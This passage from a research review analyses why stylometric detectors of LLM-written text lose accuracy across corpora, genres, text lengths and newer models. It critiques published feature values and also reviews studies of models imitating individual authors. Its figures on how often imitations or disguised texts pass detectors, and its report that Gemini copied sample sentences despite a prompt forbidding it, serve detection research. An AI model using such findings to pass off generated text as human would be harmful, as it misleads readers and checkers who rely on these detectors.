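A simple model shows how extra features can hurt. Suppose moving to a new domain raises the standardised average of feature *i* by $\delta_i$ for human and machine texts alike. If the classifier gives that feature a weight of $w_i$, every text's score changes from *s* to

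$$s' = s + \sum_i w_i \delta_i$$

In an invented example, a detector adds up one strong feature with a weight of 1 and ten weak features with a weight of 0.5 each. In the training domains, the strong feature averages −1 in human texts and +1 in machine texts, and each weak feature averages −0.1 and +0.1. A typical human text therefore scores −1.5 and a typical machine text +1.5, so a threshold of 0 works well. If each weak feature rises by 0.4 in a new domain and the strong one stays the same, every score goes up by 2, and the detector flags the typical human text, now at +0.5, as machine-written. The strong feature alone would still give −1 and +1. AUROC hardly changes in this example, because human and machine scores rise by the same amount.

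Many of the 284 features may be weak in this sense. Li and colleagues found clear differences between human and machine texts within a single domain and a single model, for instance in how often dates and ordinal numbers appeared. As they pooled more domains and models, the differences in parts of speech, phrase types and named entities nearly disappeared. A classifier can still use combinations of such features within MAGE, as the SVM's AUROC of 0.969 shows, but there is less reason to expect each feature to differ in the same direction on other corpora.

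In the earlier version of the study, with 27 models, reducing the SVM's features to lexical richness lowered its macro F1 within MAGE from 0.827 to 0.776. A researcher who chose features by their within-corpus score would therefore have kept the larger set.

The 0.894 is probably somewhat optimistic. El Attar and colleagues chose the order in which to remove groups from results on the separate set, so they used the same texts to help select the three features and then to test them. The count of words that occur nowhere else also depends on the split the text belongs to. The same essay has more such words in a small test set than in a large one, and someone checking a single essay has no split to count against.

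Text length also affects the type-token ratio. In one example from XSum, the domain where lexical richness mattered most, the human article has 978 words and punctuation marks and a ratio of 0.276, while Llama 13B's continuation has 160 words and punctuation marks and a ratio of 0.675. Much of that gap must come from length. Length can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Li and colleagues found that machine texts in MAGE were slightly longer than human ones on average (280 words against 232).

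### Does more varied training data help?

Adding more models to the training data can make a classifier worse. El Attar and colleagues showed this with a second set of ChangeMyView arguments, in which GPT, Llama and Mistral models replied directly to a post instead of continuing a human opening. An SVM trained and tested within that set reached a macro F1 of 0.988. An SVM trained on MAGE's ChangeMyView texts, with all 30 models included, scored 0.453 on the second set. Its AUROC was 0.553, so no threshold would have worked well. When they restricted both training and test texts to the model families that the two sets share, OpenAI and LLaMA, macro F1 rose to 0.849 and AUROC to 0.912.

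The restriction also removed Mistral from the test, which may have made the test easier. But Mistral wrote only a third of the machine texts, so even if all its texts had scored below every human text, removing them would have raised AUROC only to about 0.83. The rest of the improvement must come mostly from training without the other 21 models, many of them small and old. El Attar and colleagues conclude that matching the models matters more than matching the prompts. With training on the second set and testing on MAGE, the same restriction raised macro F1 from 0.769 to 0.873.

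In *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) tried varied training data on a much larger scale. An earlier detector of theirs, trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, had an F1 of only 0.54 on reviews and news, where the best system reached 0.81. They concluded that they needed the most varied training data possible. For the 2025 detection contest at PAN, a series of competitions on analyzing texts, they combined seven public datasets into a collection of 563,571 texts by people and LLMs, with 348 different model labels. More than half of the texts came from MAGE.

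The contest was demanding because PAN (2025) had instructed the models to imitate a specific human author, and the test also included models that were absent from the training data. Ochab and colleagues used LightGBM, the decision-tree method that had worked well on Wikipedia texts, with up to 4,594 frequencies of words, parts of speech and grammatical relations. PAN scored each entry by the average of five measures, including AUROC and F1.

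| Test | Ochab and colleagues | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Public validation texts | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Hidden validation texts | 0.933 | 0.971 |
| Main test | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| Final ranking | 0.844 | 0.856 |

The baseline, a linear SVM on word frequencies that gives less weight to words found in many texts, came out ahead every time. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) reports that the winning entry averaged 0.989 on the main test and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the human texts. The final ranking also covered texts that other teams had disguised to evade detection, which explains at least some of the drop from 0.921 to 0.844. In that ranking, Ochab and colleagues' detector flagged 13.1% of the human texts and missed 20.1% of the machine texts.

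They got mixed results from using fewer features. Dropping features that appeared in fewer than a tenth of the texts left 3,264. This raised the score on the hidden validation texts from 0.933 to 0.951 but lowered it on the main test from 0.921 to 0.915. A ready-made set of 195 features consistently did worse than the thousands of frequencies.

The drop from the public validation texts to the main test was only 0.055, and varied training data may partly explain why it was so small. But Ochab and colleagues did not report results for a version trained only on the contest's own 23,704 texts, which made up about 4% of their collection. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the other half a million texts helped, had no effect or, as in the ChangeMyView experiment, made detection worse.

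## Why does accuracy fall when the benchmark changes?

Part of a detector's loss of accuracy on a new corpus comes from a badly placed threshold, as it did for El Attar and colleagues' SVM, and choosing a new threshold recovers that part. A new threshold doesn't help if the features themselves no longer separate LLM prose from human writing.

### How a new genre moves every score

A new genre can shift all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, as in the example with ten weak features. Suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for human texts and on 2 for machine texts. A threshold of 1 labels 84% of each class correctly. If a new genre raises every score by 1.5, the average human text scores above the threshold, and the false-positive rate rises from 16% to 69%. The detector now catches 99% of machine texts, but with equal numbers of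 each class its accuracy falls to 65%. AUROC stays at 0.92 because machine texts still outscore human texts as often as before, and moving the threshold to 2.5 brings accuracy back to 84%.

The table compares this with three other changes, all invented.

| Change in the new corpus | Mean score, human | Mean score, machine | Standard deviation | AUROC | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Best accuracy with a new threshold |
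|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Every score rises by 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 69% | 65% | 84% |
| One of two equally strong features reverses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All features reverse | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Texts are half as long | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.84 | 24% | 76% | 76% |

When a detector relies on word predictability, a threshold that suits one corpus can flag many more human texts in another. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set one threshold for 50-token passages (a token is a word or part of a word) from Wikipedia, news and product reviews. It flagged 4.9% of the human passages overall, but 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, set thresholds for eight detectors so that each flagged at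 most 5% of the human texts in one part of GEN. On another benchmark, DetectRL-X, the same thresholds flagged between 3.9% and 30.2% of human texts. *READER* (2026) also reports that most existing detectors become less accurate when a single threshold replaces one tuned for each domain.

A researcher needs only human texts from a new genre to correct the detector's false-positive rate there. Testing whether the detector still separates human from machine writing also requires machine texts.

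### Features that change direction

A feature reverses when a high value indicates machine writing in one corpus and human writing in another. If a score depends equally on two features and one of them reverses, the two cancel and the detector does no better than chance.

Tang and colleagues found an extreme reversal between two models in the same family. One of their simplest detectors measures how probable a text is under Falcon-7B, a small language model, and treats high probability as evidence of machine writing. On GEN, its AUROC was 0.78 for GPT-OSS 120B's texts but 0.03 for GPT-OSS 20B's, which means that Falcon-7B assigned a higher probability to the human text in about 97% of pairs for the smaller model. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.97 for the smaller model but 0.22 for the larger one. The signal is strong for both models but points in opposite directions, so no single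 rule works for both.

Pooling results across models can hide this. The same detector had an AUROC of 0.43 across all eight models in GEN, so its feature appears to carry almost no information.

### Shorter texts

Shorter texts make scores noisier. Janga and Zhan derived the effect for any score that is an average over a text's tokens. Suppose a threshold gives a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ on texts of length $n_0$. If the average human score stays the same, the rate at length $n$ is

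$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. A rate of 1% becomes 5% when the texts are half as long and 12% when they are a quarter as long.

Feature rates are also averages over words, so this formula should roughly apply to stylometric scores. It would overstate the effect, because some of the variation between human texts comes from real differences between writers, which do not grow as texts get shorter.

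The average score can also change with length. Janga and Zhan set thresholds on 200-token passages and applied them to 10-token passages. The false-positive rate of Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, rose to 29.4%, although its average score for human text is the same at every length. The log-likelihood detector, which measures the probability GPT-2 assigns to a text, gave much lower average scores to short human passages. Its false-positive rate fell to 1.0%, but it also detected far fewer machine texts.

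Setting a separate threshold for each passage length keeps the false-positive rate steady, but it can't supply the information that short passages lack. With these thresholds, all the detectors flagged about 5% of human passages at every length. Binoculars, the best of them, caught 59% of machine passages at 200 tokens but only 10.5% at 10 tokens. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), on detection in Kazakh, also reports that thresholds fitted to 50-word passages cut false positives from 5.6% to 1.5%, while the detector still caught 79.4% of machine excerpts.

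### From PAN to COLING

*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of a stylometric detector on a new benchmark. The test used two contest corpora from 2025. The PAN corpus contains essays, news and fiction, and its human texts average 695 words. The COLING corpus, named after a computational linguistics conference, has shorter human texts, which average 260 words in Pudasaini and colleagues' data. Its training and development sets merge three earlier collections, including MAGE (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025, *GenAI Content Detection Task 1*).

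Pudasaini and colleagues computed 38 features, kept the best 30 for each corpus and trained four classifiers, including XGBoost, a decision-tree method like LightGBM. The table gives F1 for the machine class alone, on a scale of 0 to 100. The bottom row is what a program would score if it labelled every text as machine-written, calculated from the proportions of human and machine texts.

| Classifier | PAN → PAN | PAN → COLING | COLING → COLING | COLING → PAN |
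|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 97.3 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| Logistic regression | 95.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 82.8 |
| Random forest | 95.8 | 74.9 | 80.3 | 80.0 |
| XGBoost | 96.9 | 67.2 | 78.5 | 78.6 |
| "Machine" for every text | 78.4 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 78.4 |

Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the classifiers learn the peculiarities of a dataset instead of general signs of machine authorship. XGBoost lost about 30 points on COLING and the SVM about 21, and they take this as evidence that tree-based models overfit more than linear ones.

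The bottom row makes both conclusions less certain. All four classifiers trained on PAN scored lower on COLING than a program that labels everything as machine-written. The two linear models may look stable only because they gave almost every text that label. When the classifiers were trained on COLING and tested on PAN, only logistic regression clearly beat that program.

When tested on COLING, an SVM trained on COLING (the COLING → COLING column) did no better than one trained on PAN, and logistic regression did slightly worse. Most of the fall from the high nineties to the seventies therefore happens because these features work badly on COLING, whatever the training data.

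The best COLING classifier, a random forest, caught 6,141 of the 6,280 machine texts in a test set of 10,000. But it also flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts as machine-written, a false-positive rate of 74%. These counts give a macro F1, the contest's official measure, of about 0.61.

COLING is easier for some other detectors. Wang and colleagues' baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa neural network, was 96.2% accurate on the development set, which comes from the same three collections as the training set, and 74.9% accurate on the official test set, which comes from other sources. The 10,000 texts are probably from the development set, since 63% of them are machine-written, compared with 62% of the development set and 53% of the official test set. El Attar and colleagues' linear SVM had an AUROC of 0.969 within MAGE, which supplies nearly half of COLING's training texts. They used 284 features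 instead of 30 and only one type of prompt, but the contrast is large enough to raise doubts about how Pudasaini and colleagues computed their features.

The PAN results need a smaller correction. Pudasaini and colleagues place their SVM second on the contest's leaderboard, but their error rates exactly match whole numbers of texts in the public validation set (77 of 1,277 human texts is 6.03%, for example). The leaderboard scores come from a hidden test set, on which other systems, including PAN's own baseline, did worse than on the public texts.

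### Did the feature code change between corpora?

Pudasaini and colleagues list average feature values for the PAN, COLING and Ghostbuster corpora. Three of the features appear to have one definition in PAN and a different one in COLING and Ghostbuster.

| Feature | Definition in the paper | PAN, human | COLING, human | Ghostbuster, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech diversity | Entropy of the part-of-speech tags | 2.32 | 11.99 | 13.09 |
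| Word entropy | Entropy of the word frequencies | 5.05 | 5.90 | 6.75 |
| Hapax ratio | Words used once, divided by distinct words | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The COLING value of 12 for part-of-speech diversity can't be an entropy. The entropy of a 260-word text is at most log₂ 260, or about 8 bits, even if every word has a different tag. With the 17 tags of a common tagset, the maximum is about 4.1 bits. A value of 12 would make sense as the number of different tags in a text.

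Word entropy tends to rise with text length, yet PAN has the longest texts and the lowest entropy. A difference in units would explain this, if the PAN calculation used natural logarithms and the others used base 2. Converted to base 2, PAN's 5.05 becomes 7.29, and entropy then rises with length across the three corpora.

The hapax ratios are also in the wrong order. Short texts repeat fewer words, so COLING, with the shortest texts, should have the highest ratio. The COLING and Ghostbuster ratios may use all words as the denominator instead of distinct words. If so, dividing each by its corpus's type-token ratio would give 0.76 for COLING and 0.71 for Ghostbuster, compared with 0.68 for PAN.

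An inconsistency in part-of-speech diversity alone could ruin a transfer test. If the feature's standard deviation in PAN were 0.2, a typical COLING text would be almost 50 standard deviations from the PAN average. In a logistic regression, it could outweigh all the other features and give nearly every text the same label. If that label were "machine", F1 would be about 77, close to the 76.5 that logistic regression scored. A decision tree splitting on this feature would send every COLING text down the branch for high values, which are typical of human texts in PAN. A classifier that relies heavily on the feature would therefore miss machine texts and could score below 77. XGBoost, which relied on it most heavily, scored 67.2.

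This evidence is circumstantial. The averages may come from a different run of the code than the classifiers' inputs, and the results on Ghostbuster conflict with it. Ghostbuster's values are similar to COLING's, but a combination of the four PAN-trained classifiers reached an F1 of 94.6 there, which would be very unlikely if a dominant feature had been 50 standard deviations off. Recomputing the features for all three corpora with the same code and repeating the tests would settle the question.

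### Lexical diversity and text length

In the same list of averages, the type-token ratio, which is easy to compute consistently, appears to reverse direction between corpora. It is higher for machine texts than for human texts in PAN, lower in COLING and equal in Ghostbuster. But the machine texts are shorter in all three corpora, which by itself raises their ratio.

We can estimate how much of the difference is due to length. After *n* words, the chance that the next word is new is roughly the number of words used exactly once so far, divided by *n*. If *h* is the share of distinct words that occur only once, this gives

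$$\text{TTR}(n) \approx \text{TTR}(n_0)\left(\frac{n_0}{n}\right)^{1-h}$$

For the human texts in PAN, *h* is 0.68, the average length is 695 words, and the average ratio is 0.555. If the same writers wrote 575 words, the average length of the machine texts, their ratio should be about 0.555 × (695/575)^0.32, or 0.590. The next table compares such predictions with the actual ratios, using the corrected values of *h* for COLING and Ghostbuster.

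| Corpus | Mean words, human | Mean words, machine | Ratio, human | Ratio, machine | Human ratio predicted at the machine length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN | 695 | 575 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| COLING | 260 | 238 | 0.626 | 0.608 | 0.639 |
| Ghostbuster | 587 | 476 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.524 |

In PAN, length can account for the whole difference in type-token ratio between human and machine texts. In COLING and Ghostbuster, the machine texts' ratio is about 0.03 lower than that of human texts of the same length would be. These estimates are rough because they use averages over texts of many lengths, but they show that the difference in raw type-token ratio can reverse without any change in how a model chooses words.

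A classifier that used only this ratio would do badly on the new corpora. If it were trained on PAN, its threshold would be near 0.57, halfway between the two classes. Both COLING averages are above that threshold, and both Ghostbuster averages are below it. The classifier would therefore label typical COLING texts as machine-written and typical Ghostbuster texts as human, whether a person or a model wrote them.

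Sometimes the difference between human and machine writing really does reverse between corpora. The ChatGPT models that Kendro and colleagues tested used a more varied vocabulary than people, on a measure that does not depend on text length. The machine texts in COLING, many of them from older and smaller models, apparently have a less varied vocabulary than human writing. This limits how far we can trust the three lexical features that helped El Attar and colleagues' SVM transfer, since one of them is the type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary variety.

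### What the classifiers relied on

To find out which features mattered, Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. It starts from the model's average output and adds the features of a text one at a time, recording how much each changes the prediction. Because the result depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, the contribution of feature *i* reduces to

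$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

the feature's weight times its distance from the average.

On PAN, part-of-speech diversity, the feature with the impossible values, was by far the most important for XGBoost. On COLING, the most important were the number of paragraphs and the gzip ratio (compressed size divided by original size). Many of the features overlap, so two classifiers can assign importance to them differently while using much the same information. Pudasaini and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they argue that a detector of machine authorship would rely on the same features everywhere.

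The paragraph count is a convincing example of a bad cue. The random forest learned to associate a single paragraph with machine writing. The human texts it classified correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it wrongly flagged had a median of one. But the program counts every non-empty line as a paragraph, and the correctly classified human texts had a median length of 212 words, or about 12 words per "paragraph". That is close to the length of a line in text with fixed line breaks, so the forest may have learned which source files had such breaks. If so, removing the breaks from a human text could be enough to get it flagged.

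The gzip ratio varies with text length. Very short texts have a high ratio whoever wrote them, because they contain little repetition to compress and the file format adds a few bytes. Machine texts that the forest missed had a mean ratio of 0.72 but a median of 0.56, which suggests that a few very short texts raised the mean. Pudasaini and colleagues attribute the high mean to unusually varied writing, but length is a simpler explanation, especially since the most common length among these missed texts was 14 words.

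### Newer models and Ghostbuster

Pudasaini and colleagues also tested two of their classifiers on texts by three newer models. The table shows the share of machine texts that each classifier missed.

| Generator | Texts | SVM trained on PAN | Random forest trained on COLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 761 | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,049 | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 228 | 0.43% | 18.40% |

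The last two miss rates for the random forest, those for Gemini and DeepSeek, are probably swapped. Eight misses in Gemini's 228 texts would give 3.51%, and 193 misses in DeepSeek's 1,049 would give 18.40%, but no whole number of misses gives the percentages in the order printed. One passage in the paper also gives the forest's miss rate on GPT-5.2 as nearly 60%, which contradicts the 3.42% figure.

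Even with the right order, low miss rates are hard to interpret without human texts for comparison. The forest flagged 74% of human texts in COLING, so it would catch most machine texts just by flagging most texts of any kind. The SVM's miss rates are more informative because it flagged only 6% of human texts in PAN. It missed far more of GPT-5.2's texts than of the other models', which suggests that GPT-5.2's style differs more from that of the machine texts in PAN. The prompts could also have contributed, but without human texts on the same subjects, we can't tell whether the new material changed the SVM's scores.

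Ghostbuster contains 2,000 human texts, 2,000 by GPT-3.5 and 2,000 by Claude, covering creative writing, Reuters news and student essays. Pudasaini and colleagues in one place describe the creative writing as Wikipedia articles. Because there are two machine texts for every human one, labelling everything as machine-written would give an F1 of 80.

| Ghostbuster texts | SVM, PAN | All four classifiers, PAN | Random forest, COLING | All four classifiers, COLING |
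|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 60.2 | 92.9 | 59.4 | 77.8 |
| Reuters news | 55.8 | 96.9 | 85.6 | 91.0 |
| Student essays | 76.1 | 94.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| Average | 64.0 | 94.6 | 78.6 | 87.1 |

Pudasaini and colleagues credit the improvement to combining classifiers with different weaknesses. But an average of four classifiers is unlikely to reach 94.6 unless some of them do well alone. The SVM was the best of the four on PAN, and at least one of the others probably did much better than the SVM on Ghostbuster. Pudasaini and colleagues do not report the individual scores, so the benefit of averaging is unknown.

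Classifiers trained on PAN did very well on Ghostbuster, even though it has different human writers, different prompts and partly different models. This weakens the paper's main argument. Ghostbuster was probably so much easier than COLING because it resembles PAN in genre (essays, news and fiction) and text length.

### Changing only the domain

PAN and COLING differ in too many ways to show which difference causes the errors. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) changed one thing at a time. They collected 3,000 human texts in each of four domains: research abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Each of seven models wrote a counterpart to every text with each of six prompting methods, producing 504,000 machine texts. The researchers removed bullet points, headings and stock openings such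 as "Certainly!" so that formatting would not reveal the source.

Xia and colleagues trained a separate detector for every combination of model, domain and prompting method. Accuracy was nearly perfect under the training conditions. When only the prompting method changed, the largest losses involved prompts with three human examples, where average accuracy fell to between 80% and 89%. Detectors trained on text by Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text by Llama models. The detectors were neural networks, XLM-RoBERTa and DeBERTa, so these results are only indirect evidence about stylometric classifiers.

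Changing the domain reduced accuracy the most. Detectors trained on abstracts had accuracy as low as 57% on news written by the same model with the same kind of prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. Those trained on reviews or answers did better on news. A change of genre alone can therefore reduce accuracy as much as Reinhart and colleagues found on M4's abstracts, at least for neural detectors.

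To explain the losses, Xia and colleagues measured 80 linguistic features in every set of texts. For each feature *f*, they compared the gap between human and machine texts in training with the gap in testing:

$$\Delta_f = \left(f^{\text{train}}_{\text{human}} - f^{\text{train}}_{\text{AI}}\right) - \left(f^{\text{test}}_{\text{human}} - f^{\text{test}}_{\text{AI}}\right)$$

They then correlated this difference with accuracy. When the generator changed, many features clearly correlated with accuracy, including past-tense verbs for DeBERTa (0.42) and the pronoun "it" for XLM-RoBERTa (0.39). When the domain changed, the passive voice had the strongest correlation for both detectors, at 0.30 and 0.29.

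Testing 80 features at the usual 5% level would produce about four significant results by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides that level by the number of tests. After the correction, between 15 and 28 features remained significant for a change of generator, depending on the detector and the type of correlation, but none did for a change of domain. Xia and colleagues conclude that the loss across domains probably comes from broad shifts rather than one dominant feature.

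That may be right, but this analysis would miss some simple causes. If a new domain raises a feature equally in human and machine texts, the gap between them stays the same and $\Delta_f$ is zero, so the correlations can't detect this threshold problem. They would also miss a feature that causes equal losses in both directions. If $\Delta_f$ is 5 for training on abstracts and testing on news, it is −5 for the reverse, so the equal losses would cancel out in the correlation.

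The test for domains also had the least statistical power. Four training domains, four test domains and seven models give 112 results per detector, compared with 196 for a change of generator. With 112 independent results, a correlation would have to reach about 0.32 to remain significant after the correction, and the correlation for the passive voice fell just short.

A linear stylometric classifier would allow a more direct test because its weights are known. A researcher could multiply each weight by the change in that feature's average between benchmarks, separately for human and machine texts, to see exactly how much each feature moved each class's average score.

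## Can imitation, fine-tuning or editing close the gap?

Asking a model to imitate a writer brings its feature frequencies closer to the writer's, but a classifier trained on such imitations still recognizes most of them. Fine-tuning has defeated at least one simple stylometric measure. A model's edits to human text are even harder to detect, at least with the small set of features Shan and colleagues used.

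### Matching one sample

HAP-E already tests imitation, because its prompt specified the same style, tone and diction, yet the random forest for GPT-4o was 98.3% accurate. Even if all the errors were in academic texts, which make up about 15% of the corpus, the forest would have been right about 88% of the time on them.

Without labelled examples, the style embedding that Abbas tested did no better than guessing on academic texts. GPT-4o, also without labelled examples, told human academic texts from its own with 73% accuracy and from Llama's with 87%. Across all six genres, its accuracy was 67.7% against its own writing and 84.7% against Llama's. It detected Llama's text more often than its own in every genre, which counts against the idea that a model is especially good at detecting its own style.

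### Several samples from one author

With more samples of a person's writing, a model can try to imitate that person. An authorship test checks whether the result passes as that person's work and an LLM detector checks whether it passes as human, so a text can pass one and fail the other.

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) applies both tests to six models, using texts by 400 ordinary writers. Each model got a summary of a real text and five other samples by the same author, and had to write the text in that author's style. Four of the models also worked from the summary alone, for comparison. The table shows how often a neural network placed the right author among its top five guesses, and how often GPTZero, a commercial LLM detector, labelled Gemini 2.0 Flash's texts as human.

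| Genre | Right author, real text | Right author, no samples | Right author, five samples | "Human", no samples | "Human", five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 94.9% | 87.7% | 92.2% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Emails | 79.8% | 28.9% | 59.6% | 1.9% | 54.3% |
| Forum posts | 89.7% | 19.1% | 35.6% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Blogs | 95.5% | 19.6% | 44.3% | 0.8% | 18.7% |

Gemini scored almost as high on news without seeing any of the journalist's work, so the high scores for that genre have little to do with imitation. Journalists tend to cover their own subjects, and the summary reveals the subject. In the other genres, samples helped a good deal, but the imitations still fell well short of the real texts. Varying the number of samples from two to ten made little difference.

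GPTZero labelled at least 99% of the real texts as human. It caught GPT-4o's imitations much more often than Gemini's, labelling as human 16.9% of GPT-4o's emails and less than 1% of its texts of any other kind. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPTZero is tuned to OpenAI's models, so the difference may not mean that Gemini imitates human writing better.

They also measured style with counted features. For each author, they built a profile from word categories and syntactic patterns, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from a text *x* to that profile:

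$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the vector of the author's average feature values, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. A difference counts for less if the author often varies that much. Imitations written with samples were closer to the author's profile than texts written without them, but the author's own texts were closest.

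On a subset of the blogs, the imitations matched the right author's profile 82.7% of the time, about as often as real blog posts did (81.9%). GPTZero still labelled only 9% of the imitations as human. A model can copy the habits that distinguish one blogger from another, such as frequent exclamation marks, and still overuse constructions that no blogger uses much.

### Newer models and stricter authorship tests

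*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product. The researchers measured stylistic distance with LUAR, another style embedding. The average distance was 0.20 between two reviews by the same person and 0.37 between two by different people. They counted any distance under 0.265 as a match.

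Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.38 and matched its target 2.5% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek 3.2 and both versions of GPT 5.2 averaged more than 0.43 and almost never matched. Their imitations were further from the target than a typical review by another person.

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.30 and matched 32.5% of the time, but largely by copying. With each of the two prompts, its 200 reviews contained around 700 sentences copied word for word from the samples, even though one prompt forbade copying. Detailed stylistic guidance in the prompt made little difference for most models and made Grok clearly worse.

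The researchers then trained a random forest on counts of words and word pairs from these imitations and the human reviews. It recognized more than 95% of the human reviews but fewer than 74% of Gemini's, which it most often mistook for human. Some of its success may come from typing conventions. Six contractions, including "I've" and "don't", each appear twice among its most important features, probably because some texts use straight apostrophes and others curly ones.

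In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in other people's styles. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to several rounds of planning, and none was consistently better than the others. Six authorship verification methods mostly rejected the imitations.

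On emails, the neural network LUAR rejected GPT-4o's imitations 69% more often than real emails by other people. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, it rejected at most 59% of those real emails, so it was weak at telling which colleague wrote an email. Zeng and Nini suggest that such networks may be detecting machine text as a side effect. With all texts cut to the same length, the imitations had higher lexical diversity and entropy than the writing of the person being imitated. Two methods based on counted features were slightly worse at rejecting imitations than real texts by other people, but they still rejected most of the imitations.

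Wang and colleagues also report that their own authorship checker accepted about 96% of email imitations, which seems to conflict with these results. But the checker accepted about 85% of emails even when the models hadn't seen any samples. It compared each imitation with the real email that had been summarized, so shared content could make them look like the same person's work. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o the same source text for every target in a genre, which removes that advantage.

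More elaborate attacks can do better. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* cites a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which open models fooled authorship checkers in up to 78% of impersonation attempts. Text that fools an authorship checker would not necessarily fool a detector trained on LLM text.

### Fine-tuning on an author or genre

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning adjusts them to fit new text. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on Russian diaries. They compared three human collections with eight sets of generated diary entries, four from fine-tuned models and four from prompted models that were given two entries by the writer Mikhail Prishvin. They cut each of the eleven collections to 6,000 tokens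 and treated it as a single text.

Three of the four fine-tuned models were made with LoRA, which trains less than 1% of a model's weights. One was trained on Prishvin's diaries, one on the diaries of 20 randomly chosen people, and one on work diaries by more than 100 people. The fourth was made with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one text in a pair over the other. In each pair, the preferred text was by Prishvin and the rejected one by another diarist.

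Ordinary Burrows's Delta, computed on the 1,000 most common words, easily picked out the DPO model's text and the prompted imitations, but could not tell the LoRA model's imitation of Prishvin from his own writing. The DPO result is unsurprising because people wrote both texts in every training pair, so the pairs contained no examples of how human writing differs from the model's.

Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya then replaced single words with three-word sequences, and Delta's average difference with the cosine distance:

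$$\Delta_{\cos}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i z_i(A)\,z_i(B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i(A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i z_i(B)^2}}$$

This measure compares the pattern of two texts' z-scores and ignores the scores' overall size. The researchers grouped similar collections and scored the groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groups match the true categories exactly and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

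| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance, single words | 0.12 |
| Neural classifier (RuModernBERT) | 0.28 |
| Burrows's Delta, single words | 0.53 |
| Cosine distance, three-word sequences | 0.70 |

Three-word sequences cleanly separated the human collections from all the machine ones. The main error was grouping the LoRA-tuned Prishvin imitation with the prompted imitations, which are also machine-written.

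The evidence is thin, though. The researchers chose the best of several methods using the same eleven data points they report. In a second test on another Russian corpus, they pooled all the human texts into one data point, so clean separation there means only that this point stood apart from 13 others. The LoRA models also wrote a fair amount of nonsense, including invented words. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya think three-word sequences work because they capture a text's coherence. But garbled text would produce odd sequences anyway, and a more capable model might be harder to detect.

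Some evidence from outside stylometry suggests that fine-tuned models imitate people better than prompted ones do. Abbas describes an experiment, *IMPersona*, in which models posed as particular people in text chats with those people's acquaintances. The fine-tuned models were more convincing than the prompted ones, although they sometimes jumped between topics.

### Editing human text

In the other half of GEN, LLMs edit human-written texts. Shan and colleagues had Qwen 72B, Llama 70B and GPT-OSS 120B edit 1,000 human texts with 31 prompts, such as requests to fix the grammar, shorten the text or make it friendlier. They set aside the edits of 20 texts for training, which left 273,420 edited texts.

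They measured each edit as the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. This ratio was at least 60% for over half of the edited texts, so "editing" here often means thorough rewriting.

The table gives AUROC for logistic regression on the 14 features and for EditLens, a neural detector that scores how much an LLM has changed a text.

| Detector | Human or generated | Edited or generated | Human or edited |
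|---|---|---|---|
| 14 features | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| EditLens (Llama version) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Average of both scores | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The features easily distinguish edited text from fully generated text but are much worse at distinguishing it from human text. At a threshold that flags 5% of human texts, they detect 34% of edited texts, while EditLens detects 91%.

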